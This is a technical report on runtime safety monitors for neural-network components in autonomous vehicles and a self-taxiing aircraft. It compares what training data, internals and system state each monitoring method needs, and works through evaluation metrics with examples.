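# Black-box and white-box detection of unsafe inputs in learning-enabled systems: what information each method needs

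## What a safety monitor does and what it may be allowed to see

A learning-enabled system is a machine or vehicle in which at least one part learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. This learned component is usually a neural network, and it may recognise pedestrians in a car's camera image or estimate an aircraft's position on a runway. Training data cover only some of the situations the system will meet, so engineers cannot verify a learned component in advance as fully as they verify ordinary software. Many designs therefore add a safety monitor, a mechanism that observes the running system and raises an alarm when it predicts that the system will break a safety requirement.

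The system integrator, the company that builds the whole system, often buys the learned component from a supplier and receives neither the training data nor the network's internals. This restricts the monitors it can build, because different monitors need different information. Researchers disagree about what a monitor should check. Some think it should compare each new input with the training data and flag any input that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those data. Others think it should check the network's internals for signs of trouble. A third group thinks it should track the behaviour of the whole system and forecast where that behaviour leads.

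### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, study an aircraft that steers itself along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The system has few parts, which makes it a convenient running example. A camera photographs the runway, and a neural network uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A proportional controller, which steers harder the larger the error, turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves and the camera takes the next image from the new position, so the network's earlier outputs affect its later inputs.

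The network is TinyTaxiNet, a small open-source model. Earlier studies of the same task used TaxiNet, a larger network from Boeing, but Sharifi and colleagues could not get access to it. Their position was roughly that of an integrator.

The aircraft has to satisfy two safety requirements: stay within 5 metres of the centreline and within 5 degrees of its direction. A safety metric expresses each requirement as a continuous number that shows how close the system is to breaking it. For distance the metric is

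y = |c| − 5,

where c is the true distance from the centreline in metres. At 3 metres the metric is −2. At 5 metres it reaches zero, and any value of zero or above means that the aircraft has broken the requirement.

Such a breach can take a while to develop. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a paper on protecting perception systems against deliberate attack, uses a similar aircraft taxiing at a constant 5 metres per second. If the aircraft points 5 degrees off the line, it drifts sideways by about 0.44 metres each second and takes more than eleven seconds to get from the centreline to the limit. A monitor that detected the drift early would have time to block the network's output and hand control to a less efficient but trustworthy component, or to stop the vehicle.

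Safety monitors are older than neural networks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a factory robot that must not collide with a person. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. This rule is simple, and engineers can trust it because they can trust the laser. Camera-based systems rarely allow such a rule. No simple rule can locate the centreline from pixel values, for example, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks that could serve as a check.

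### Mispredictions and safety violations

A misprediction is a wrong output of the learned component, whether or not harm follows. A safety violation occurs when the whole system breaks a stated safety requirement. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly defines a violation as the system's failure to meet a specified requirement, and distinguishes it from a hazard, which is only a condition that may cause harm.

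A network's mistake often doesn't put the system in danger. Sharifi and colleagues describe a car whose network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, but the car still keeps a safe distance and nobody is in danger. For the taxiing aircraft, a 2-metre error in the network's distance estimate can be more or less dangerous. If the aircraft is really 1 metre from the line and the network reports 3, the controller steers back too sharply, but the safety metric is near −4 and there is plenty of room to correct. If the aircraft is really 4.5 metres from the line and the network reports 2.5, the controller steers back too weakly, and the metric is at −0.5, so a little more drift leads to a violation.

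Some violations also look unremarkable while they happen. In many of the simulated runs, TinyTaxiNet mistook an imaginary line, parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres away, for the centreline itself, and the aircraft kept taxiing along it with the correct heading but in the wrong position. Sharifi and colleagues suggest this explains why 52% of the scenarios included a distance violation, while 21.9% included a heading violation. They also point out that accidents can arise from the interaction of components that are each reliable. A monitor that checks only the network's accuracy would not detect such a case.

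A safety monitor therefore ideally recognises safety-violating inputs, which are inputs to the learned component that, in their operating context, lead to a safety violation. Flagging the carriage is correct for a monitor that targets mispredictions but a false alarm for one that targets violations. Scores from the two kinds of monitor are not directly comparable, even when studies of both report "failures detected".

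### Ten kinds of information

A monitor can use information from the component, its supplier, and the surrounding system. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Activations are the values that the artificial neurons take for a particular input. Gradients measure how much the output would change if the input or an internal value changed slightly.

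Engineers need some kinds of information only to build the monitor, and other kinds both to build it and to run it. The difference matters because a supplier can hand over a dataset once, but the component has to output its activations with every image for as long as the vehicle is in service.

| Information | On the taxiing aircraft | To build the monitor | To run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images | Sample images, to establish what is normal | Each new image, if the monitor judges images |
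| Outputs | Estimated distance and heading | Recorded estimates | Each new estimate, if the monitor judges outputs |
| Output probabilities | None: the network returns plain numbers | Recorded probabilities, to set a threshold | Each new probability |
| Training and test data | The images behind the network, with true positions | Yes, to learn what the network has seen | Usually no, though some methods keep a stored copy or summary |
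| Architecture and weights | The layers and parameters of TinyTaxiNet | Yes, to copy or alter the network | Yes, if the monitor runs an altered copy |
| Activations and gradients | Internal values for one image | Yes, to record typical patterns | Yes, for every image |
| Right to retrain | Permission to train new versions | Yes, for some methods | No |
| Failure labels | Records of which moments preceded a breach | For some methods, and always for testing | No |
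| Simulator | X-Plane 11 | Yes, if real runs are too few or too dangerous | No |
| State of the system | True position, heading, cloud cover, time of day | Recorded together with each run | Yes, at each time step |

A monitor has no failure labels at run time, because nobody yet knows whether a failure will follow. Some methods are also built without them. For example, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) sets the alarm threshold for a simulated self-driving car from runs in ordinary sunny weather, and uses recorded failures to measure how well the monitor works.

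The state of the system belongs to the integrator, but the integrator still has to measure it. Sharifi and colleagues calculate the true distance between the aircraft and the centreline from their GPS locations. To obtain the same quantity on a real aircraft, an integrator would need a source of position that does not depend on the camera network and is accurate enough to enforce a 5-metre limit.

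Dario and colleagues attach three monitors to their system for detecting the runway in images taken during landing, and each monitor requires different information. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the permitted approach. Building it requires the written operating limits, and running it requires the state of the system. The second measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and rejects images whose values were rare in the training data. Building it requires that training data, but running it requires only the inputs. The third compares activations from the layer just before the output with the patterns that accompanied correct detections in training. Building it requires training data, labels and activations, and running it requires the activations for each new image. The first two monitors can reject an image before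 the network processes it, but the third has to wait until the network has nearly finished.

Building the forecasting monitor of Sharifi and colleagues requires simulator runs. Once built, the monitor needs the network's outputs, the scenario and recent values of the safety metric to operate.

### Why "black-box" misleads

Papers usually reduce a method's information requirements to a single label. In ordinary software testing, a black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, and a white-box method uses the internals. Training data fit neither description well, and authors have classified them in four different ways.

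Sharifi and colleagues count methods that need training or test data as black-box because they use nothing from inside the model, but acknowledge in a footnote that Riccio and colleagues call such methods data-box in their survey. Grewal and colleagues also use "black-box" and concede in a footnote that "data-box" would be more accurate. Andrea Stocco is an author of both papers, so the looser usage is a convention in this line of work more than a disagreement between research groups.

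The literature on auditing AI systems classifies access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places training data under "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and internal evaluation results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the same scheme. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, includes training data in white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that real access is often fragmented, and that an investigator may have a model's weights without its training data.

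Papers also classify other kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning a model (training it further) as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) excludes custom fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs and configuration but not the model's internals, and Dario and colleagues use it to mean permission to observe anything in the model but not to retrain it. Casper and colleagues class output probabilities as grey-box, while Sharifi and colleagues list a method that relies on them as white-box.

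This confusion has practical consequences for an integrator. SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, learns to reconstruct the images on which the driving network was trained, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. Several papers describe it as black-box, but fitting it to a purchased component requires the supplier's training images, which an integrator relying on that label would not expect. The white-box label can be equally unhelpful. Deep Ensembles, one of the methods that Grewal and colleagues test, trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data and measures how far their outputs disagree. It requires the architecture, the training data and the right to train new copies, but it does not inspect or modify the original network.

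*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) replaces the black-box and white-box categories with levels of access, from a model's output to its raw scores to its hidden layers, and treats data and computing power as separate resources. In the paper's audit experiments, these resources could sometimes substitute for deeper access, to an extent that depended on the task. "Data" here means the number of queries an auditor may put to the model, not the data used to train it.

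This report uses the labels more narrowly. A black-box method takes only inputs and outputs from the learned component. It may also use a simulator, the integrator's own sensors, and output probabilities if the component delivers them in normal operation. A data-box method needs training or test data but no internals. A white-box method needs the architecture, weights, activations or gradients, whether or not it also needs training data. Under these definitions, SelfOracle is data-box, while Deep Ensembles and the activation check on the landing system are white-box.

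### How researchers score a monitor

Most monitors produce a continuous score, commonly an uncertainty score, which is meant to rise when the component's output is less trustworthy. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, and each decision whether to raise an alarm turns out to be correct or incorrect.

Recall is the share of failures the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Both depend on when the alarms occur. Grewal and colleagues look for alarms in windows up to three seconds before the car leaves the road, because earlier work in the same simulator suggests that three seconds are enough to avoid the failure at 30 miles per hour.

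Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers often combine the two. The F3 score is

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. It is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall carries nine tenths of the weight. Consider a monitor with precision 0.5 and recall 0.9. The numerator is 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the denominator is 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4, which gives 0.83. With the values reversed, the numerator is still 4.5, but the denominator becomes 8.1 + 0.5 = 8.6 and the score falls to 0.52. The more familiar F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would give both monitors 0.64.

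For every 100 failures, the first monitor misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms, while the second misses 50 and raises about 6. Grewal and colleagues prefer F3 because a missed failure in safety-critical work is far worse than a false alarm. On the runway, a missed failure may let the aircraft leave the pavement, while a false alarm may only cause an unnecessary stop.

The preference for recall can go too far. A monitor that always sounds its alarm has perfect recall, and its precision is 0.5 on a test set where half the cases are failures. This gives it an F3 of 0.91, higher than either monitor above, although it is useless. Dario and colleagues therefore separately report an "availability cost", the proportion of safe situations that the monitor wrongly rejects.

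Precision also depends on how common failures are in the test. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe moments has a precision of 0.99 if the test contains 100 safe moments. If the test contains 100,000, which is closer to ordinary operation, the same monitor raises 1,000 false alarms and its precision drops to 0.08. Many studies deliberately collect a large number of failures, so their figures probably overstate how precise the monitor would be in ordinary operation.

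AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a monitor separates failures from non-failures without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-failures score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but an integrator has to pick one threshold before the aircraft moves, and two monitors with the same AUROC can miss considerably different numbers of failures at the chosen threshold.

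## The case for comparing inputs with the training data

When developers report that a neural network is accurate, they have usually measured it on images much like those it learned from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, use learning theory to explain why this matters. Let D be the probability distribution that produced the training images. The network's error rate is

E = Pr(Λ(x) ≠ y), with x drawn from D,

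where Λ(x) is the network's output for image x and y is the correct answer. According to the theory, successful training very probably makes E small. This guarantee covers only images drawn from D. If all the training images show sunny roads, it does not extend to a snowy road, where the lane markings may have disappeared. Web applications check what a user types and reject malformed entries before processing them, and Zhang and colleagues propose that a car check its camera images in the same way. It would ask the driver to take over when an image does not appear to come from D.

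Nobody can calculate the probability of an image under D directly, because an image has many thousands of numbers and D has no simple formula. These monitors therefore measure how closely the new image resembles the training images.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle to compare inputs with the training data, mainly for practical reasons. Such a monitor works with any architecture and requires no changes to the driving network and no examples of failure. Developers rarely have examples of the conditions that matter most, since they would have added any they foresaw to the training data. Stocco and Calzana also consider output probabilities an unreliable guide to the confidence of complex networks. Their example is a network trained only on highways, which will still produce a steering angle on a narrow city street.

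Some researchers still support comparing inputs with the training data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Knoll and Rottmann (2025) convert images into features with a vision foundation model, a large network pre-trained on general images. They then estimate how densely the training images fill each region of the feature space, and treat new images in sparse regions as suspect. Their method identified out-of-distribution inputs better than existing detectors, but identifying such inputs is a different task from predicting crashes.

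### How SelfOracle turns images into alarms

The main part of SelfOracle is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it from the code. The code is too short to store every detail, so the autoencoder relies on patterns that the training images share. As a result, it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes much less accurately than familiar ones.

Stocco and Calzana collected the training images in the Udacity driving simulator by driving ten laps on each of three tracks in normal conditions. They trained the driving networks on 41,546 images from the central camera. They trained the autoencoder on these and the images from two side cameras, 124,638 in total. *MarMot* (2023), which compares SelfOracle with another monitor, also trains the autoencoder on the driving network's training images, on the grounds that a company adopting the tool would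 most likely do the same.

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the pixels of an image x and those of its reconstruction x′:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x[c][i, j] − x′[c][i, j])²

Here W and H are the width and height of the image, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel (i, j) in every channel c. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the reconstruction is off by 0.2 everywhere, the error is 0.04.

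To decide whether 0.04 is high, SelfOracle needs to know which errors are normal. Stocco and Calzana assume that the error of each pixel follows a normal distribution with its own variance. The sum of the squared errors then approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers with density

f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α),

where α controls the shape, β controls the scale and the gamma function Γ(α) makes the total probability equal 1. They choose the α and β that make the errors recorded in normal driving most likely. In their worked example α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is α/β, or 0.038.

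The threshold θ depends on the false-alarm rate ε that the integrator will tolerate in normal driving:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F is the cumulative gamma distribution, so a fraction ε of normal errors should lie above θ.

While the car drives, the autoencoder reconstructs each new image. A single odd frame seldom affects the driving, so SelfOracle averages the most recent reconstruction errors and raises an alarm when the average crosses the threshold.

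### What the tolerated rate means in practice

A monitor that makes one independent decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 36 false alarms an hour if every input were safe. The table applies this calculation to the gamma curve from the worked example.

| Tolerated rate | Threshold on the error | False alarms in normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 180 an hour |
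| 1% | 0.065 | 36 an hour |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 3.6 an hour |
| 0.001% | 0.096 | About one in 28 hours |

If each alarm stops the car or hands control to a person, only the lowest rate looks tolerable, but an integrator would have little evidence for the threshold that gives it. At 10 to 13 frames a second, the 41,546 central images amount to about an hour of driving, which is unlikely to contain an event that happens once in 28 hours. The threshold would depend on the gamma curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there are almost no data to check it.

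Successive real frames are not independent because they show nearly the same scene, so a patch of glare that spoils one reconstruction will probably spoil the next few dozen. At a 5% rate, the score is still above the threshold for about 180 seconds of each hour, but these seconds are clustered in runs. If each run lasts ten seconds, the driver gets 18 long alarms instead of 180 short ones.

Correlation between frames also makes averaging less useful, because averaging only removes fluctuations that differ from frame to frame. It makes the fitted curve less certain than the number of images suggests, because Stocco and Calzana's fit treats every frame as independent evidence, while an hour of laps on three tracks contains far fewer distinct scenes than frames. When they score the monitor, however, they count only the first alarm in a series, since it would already have triggered a response.

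### The original test

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was normal driving. The other seven were rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The effects grew and faded over 60-second periods.

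The test counted collisions and driving off the road as misbehaviours, so it measured safety violations by the whole system, even though the monitor checked only images. An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the misbehaviour.

With a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its codes, SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 misbehaviours (77%) at the 5% threshold, where the measured false-alarm rate in normal driving was 4.6%. At the 1% threshold, the measured false-alarm rate was 0.2% and recall fell to 56%. Stocco and Calzana's introduction gives a 1% false-alarm rate for the 77% result, which their detailed results do not support.

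An hour contains about 1,200 three-second windows, so these rates mean roughly 55 and 2 false alarms an hour. Stocco and Calzana also tried stricter thresholds, but recall fell close to zero, and they describe the resulting predictor as useless. SelfOracle therefore could not provide useful warnings at a rate near one false alarm in 28 hours.

The monitor raised more false alarms in unusual weather. At the 5% threshold, it flagged 11.9% of the safe windows in the altered conditions, and only 28% of its alarms there preceded a misbehaviour. This follows from the method, because light rain makes an image look unlike the training data even though the network may still drive safely through it.

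The choice of autoencoder also mattered. A version of SelfOracle that predicts each frame from the frames before it had an AUROC of 0.915, almost equal to the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but it caught only 10% of misbehaviours at the 5% threshold. SelfOracle sets the threshold using only data from normal driving, which contain no information about how far the score will rise before a crash.

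The claim of warnings up to 6 seconds ahead comes from a separate analysis, in which Stocco and Calzana moved the prediction window further back from the misbehaviour. They found that the balance of precision and recall across all thresholds declined only slightly. They advise caution, because the simulated weather was designed to worsen gradually and signs of trouble appeared long before the car failed. There would be no such early signs if a pedestrian stepped suddenly into the road.

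### Other monitors built on the training data

DeepRoad measures resemblance as a distance. It passes each image through VGGNet, an existing network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and extracts features that describe the image's content and texture. Principal component analysis, a method for summarising many numbers with a few, reduces these features to three values. The score is the average distance between the new image and the 100 nearest of 600 sampled training images. Zhang and colleagues average over 100 images because a single unusual training image could otherwise make an unusual input look normal.

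At one threshold, DeepRoad rejected all the rainy images in Zhang and colleagues' test, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. These figures are weak evidence about safety because the researchers did not measure whether a driving network failed on the rejected images. The sunny images came from the same Udacity collection as the training images, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube videos, so some of the measured distance may come from differences in cameras and roads rather than weather.

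Stocco and Calzana tested DeepRoad against actual misbehaviours. At the 5% threshold, it caught 33% of them and raised false alarms in 9.7% of safe windows in the altered conditions. SelfOracle caught 77%, with false alarms in 11.9% of those windows. The original DeepRoad code was not public, so they wrote their own version, but they gave it five times as many reference images. They also found that it was too slow and used too much memory for use on the road.

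*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) keeps SelfOracle's reconstruction error and its way of setting the threshold, and adds automatic responses. When the error slightly exceeds the threshold, DeepGuard first waits in case it subsides, then issues a lane-departure warning. If the error is larger, it also slows the car, and at the highest level it applies the emergency brakes and returns control to the driver. Hussain and colleagues set the threshold for the highest level after observing that most collisions happened above an error of 0.069, so this part of the design did use examples of failure.

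DeepGuard predicted 93% of misbehaviours on Chauffeur, 83% on DAVE-2 and 80% on Epoch. On Epoch its responses prevented 89% of the predicted misbehaviours, so about 29% of all misbehaviours there still occurred. Hussain and colleagues compare the 93% with SelfOracle's 77%, but the 77% combines all three networks, and DeepGuard's combined figure is 84%. Their SelfOracle results also match Stocco and Calzana's published numbers, including the individual alarm counts, while the DeepGuard results come from new simulations. The seven-point gap between the combined figures may therefore reflect differences between the test runs as well as between the monitors.

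Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, apply a related idea to a taxiing aircraft. Their monitor predicts how far the network's estimate of the distance to the centreline will be from the truth, and how uncertain that prediction is. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new case from the known values of similar cases. In its standard form, the prediction has

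mean = K(X′, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · E

variance = K(X′, X′) − K(X′, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · K(X, X′)

where X stands for the stored cases, E for the network's known errors on them and X′ for the new case. K measures how strongly the errors on two cases should be related, and it shrinks as the cases become less alike.

The calculation is simplest with one stored case. Suppose the network was wrong by 1 metre on that case, and that errors in general have a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the new case has a correlation of 0.9 with the stored one, the predicted error is 0.9 metres and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44 metres. If the correlation is 0.1, the predicted error is 0.1 metres and its standard deviation is almost 1 metre. This high uncertainty shows that the stored case provides almost no information about the new one, so the small predicted error is not reassuring.

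Asaadi and colleagues built the monitor from 600 simulated images taken at noon in clear and overcast weather. On other images from those conditions, 68% of the network's errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected of a normal distribution. Uncertainty was noticeably higher in fog and at 6 p.m. It was also high during about the first 350 frames of a run in clear noon conditions, and the researchers suspect that the 600 images did not cover those frames well enough. They plan to study in future work how this uncertainty relates to the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

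Sharifi and colleagues classify this monitor as black-box, but it is strictly white-box because it compares activations from the network's first fully connected layer instead of raw images. Running the Gaussian process on high-dimensional data such as images takes a lot of computation, so *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) uses a collection of 280 decision trees instead.

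The four monitors have the following requirements:

| Monitor | To build | To run |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | The component's training images | Each new image |
| DeepRoad | The component's training images and a public image network | Each new image and stored features of sampled training images |
| DeepGuard | The component's training images and trial runs that include crashes | Each new image and control over speed and brakes |
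| Gaussian-process monitor | Training images with true positions, the network's estimates and its activations | Activations for each new image and the stored cases |

Like SelfOracle, DeepRoad and DeepGuard are data-box methods.

### Faults in the component itself

According to Grewal and colleagues, the main criticism of SelfOracle is that its only connection to the driving network is their shared training set. Images that resemble the training data are usually easy for both the autoencoder and the driving network, but the driving network may still fail on them if its developers chose an unsuitable architecture or poor training settings. If an integrator replaced a good driving network with a badly trained one, SelfOracle would give each image the same score as before.

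The original test shows the opposite problem, in which the monitor raises alarms about inputs the network can handle. Chauffeur had 121 misbehaviours, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. SelfOracle's precision was only 20% on Chauffeur, against about 33% on the other two. Chauffeur drove safely through more of the unusual weather, but SelfOracle still raised alarms about it.

Familiar images can also precede a violation. In the runway simulations described earlier, the aircraft sometimes followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline. If the training data included views from that part of the runway, a monitor that compares images would probably raise no alarm. Ferreira and colleagues make the general point in their survey that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are unsafe.

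Results from image classification are also discouraging, though they transfer poorly to driving. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested on 79 datasets three monitors built from training data, and found them no more accurate than random guessing. Only one of the three examined the inputs, while the others examined the network's layers or outputs, so the result casts more doubt on training data as a reference than on input comparison. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), SelfOracle caught about 11% of errors on ordinary image classifiers, against 61% for a monitor that uses the network's internals. However, SelfOracle's design assumes video in which successive frames change little.

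Defenders of input comparison reply that independence from the component also makes the monitor portable. Hussain and colleagues emphasise that DeepGuard can be attached to any driving model and requires no knowledge of it. Stocco and Calzana used SelfOracle with three different architectures, including one that bases each steering angle on 100 consecutive images. If a supplier redesigns its network but trains it on the same data, the integrator can keep the existing monitor.

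Independence also protects the monitor from some of the component's faults. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian process may perform badly if the network produces similar activations for very different images. The network's failure to distinguish the images would then cause errors in the monitor too. SelfOracle avoids this problem because it works from the pixels.

A portable monitor still depends on a particular dataset. Suppose the supplier adds snowy roads to the training data and retrains the network. A version of SelfOracle built on the old images would keep raising alarms in snow, even if the new network handled it well. The integrator would need the supplier's new images to update the monitor, unless images the integrator had collected itself would work.

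## The case for looking inside the learned component

Two neural networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights behave alike on familiar images but can behave differently on new ones. SelfOracle would produce identical scores for both. Ferreira and colleagues describe the principle behind a rival group of monitors, which is that the training data do not fully capture what a model has learned and that its weights contain crucial information. On this view, a monitor needs information from a particular network to predict that network's failures.

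*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes et al., 2022) connects this argument with SOTIF, a safety standard for road vehicles. SOTIF lists two root causes of failure for a self-driving car: conditions that its developers did not foresee, such as a new type of road, and faults in the model itself, such as an unsuitable architecture. Monitors that compare inputs with the training data are designed only for unforeseen conditions.

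To test monitors on faults in the model, Stocco and colleagues used 20 deliberately faulty versions of the driving network DAVE-2. Each contained a typical development mistake, such as wrongly labelled training images or a poorly chosen learning rate, and each drove in the sunny conditions it was trained in. One of them drove straight off the road at a right-hand bend. SelfOracle's reconstruction error crossed its threshold only after the car had left the track, because the earlier images were unremarkable. A score calculated from the network's gradients rose sharply a few seconds before the car left the road. The researchers selected this example, so it does not establish how often such warnings occur, but it shows that a network can contain signs of failure that are missing from the image.

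Methods that use information from the network differ widely in the access they need. Some need only the probabilities a classifier normally returns, while others need a collection of recorded failures or permission to retrain the classifier.

### Confidence in the output

A network that sorts images into classes calculates one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

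p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these probabilities is low. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes this maximum softmax probability as a strong baseline, and Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call it the standard failure predictor. The monitor needs only an interface that returns probabilities, so it counts as black-box here.

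Neural networks can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the networks assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the ten digits, so the networks cannot output "none of these". The same problem can occur with familiar kinds of image. In an example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a network classifies an 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence.

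*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains how a classifier can assign high probability to a class on unfamiliar inputs. Training fits a single function to the data. Far from the data, that function extrapolates, and the gap between its logits can grow large without evidence to support it. Softmax then turns the large gap into a probability close to 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995.

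A network can also map quite different inputs to the same values in its final layer, and no score calculated from those values can tell such inputs apart. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), which reviews earlier work on softmax, reports that this overlap causes more failures than extrapolation does. Shin and Kim note that some changes in a network's internal features barely affect the largest softmax probability, so that probability cannot reveal them, however unusual they are.

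Researchers have therefore tried to calculate better scores from the raw logits. One option is to use the largest logit directly. Another is the energy score, the logarithm of Σ exp(z_j). Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose the average gap between the largest logit and the others. The scores can disagree considerably, as three sets of logits show:

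| Logits | Softmax maximum | Largest logit | Energy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67 | 12 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| 12, 1, 0 | 0.99998 | 12 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

The second input looks about as trustworthy as the third by the largest logit and the energy score, even though the network barely favors one class over the others. It looks no more trustworthy than the first by the softmax maximum and the average gap. The gap improves on the softmax maximum because it does not saturate. Inputs with gaps of 20 and 40 both get a probability that rounds to exactly 1 in single precision, so only the gap can still rank them.

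No score is best for every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them on image classifiers, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On MobileNetV3, 64% of unfamiliar images also passed under the energy score and 75% under the softmax maximum. On ResNet-50d, 86% passed under the energy score and 78% under the softmax maximum. An integrator would therefore have to test the scores on its own component, and even the better of these two scores let most unfamiliar images through on each network.

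The scores also differ in what the supplier must provide. Softmax preserves the differences between logits, because log p_1 − log p_2 = z_1 − z_2, so an integrator can calculate the average gap from a complete and sufficiently precise list of probabilities. The largest logit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, so they require the logits themselves.

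Some refinements of logit-based scores use only logits while the system runs, but building them requires access to the component's internals. Liang and colleagues improve their score by leaving out the least likely classes, and they use internal features from up to 100 familiar samples to help choose how many to keep. Shijo and colleagues tune theirs with 100,000 training images and features from the layer before the output. ODIN, a method that Cheng and colleagues describe, first divides the logits by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme, which requires no access to the internals. It then alters each image slightly in the direction that raises the largest score, which requires gradients at run time.

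Ferreira and colleagues add that output scores seem to be worse at detecting a model's errors than at recognising unusual inputs. These scores also apply mainly to classifiers, so a softmax score cannot monitor TinyTaxiNet, which returns no probabilities.

### The normal range of each neuron

A monitor with access to a hidden layer can check whether the network is processing an image in its usual way. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) assume that images of the same class produce similar activations in the layers near the output. They run the trained network on labelled images and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each class, they record the lowest and highest value of every neuron in the chosen layer. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

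At run time, the monitor looks up the box for the class that the network has just predicted and raises an alarm if the new activations lie outside it. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. Five training images of one class, here called A, gave these pairs of activations:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The box for class A therefore runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The box for class B runs from 0.30 to 0.52 and from 0.45 to 0.51. Suppose the network now assigns four new images to class A:

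| Activations | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.35 | Accepted | Both values are in range |
| 0.10, 0.35 | Alarm | The first neuron is too high |
| 0.40, 0.48 | Alarm | Both values are out of range for A, though normal for B |
| 0.04, 0.39 | Accepted | Both values are in range, though no training image combined them |

As the last case shows, a box accepts combinations of neuron values that never occurred in training, because it treats each neuron separately. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each. The Mahalanobis distance, which Cheng and colleagues also explain, accounts for how neurons vary together, but it assumes that their values follow a multivariate normal distribution.

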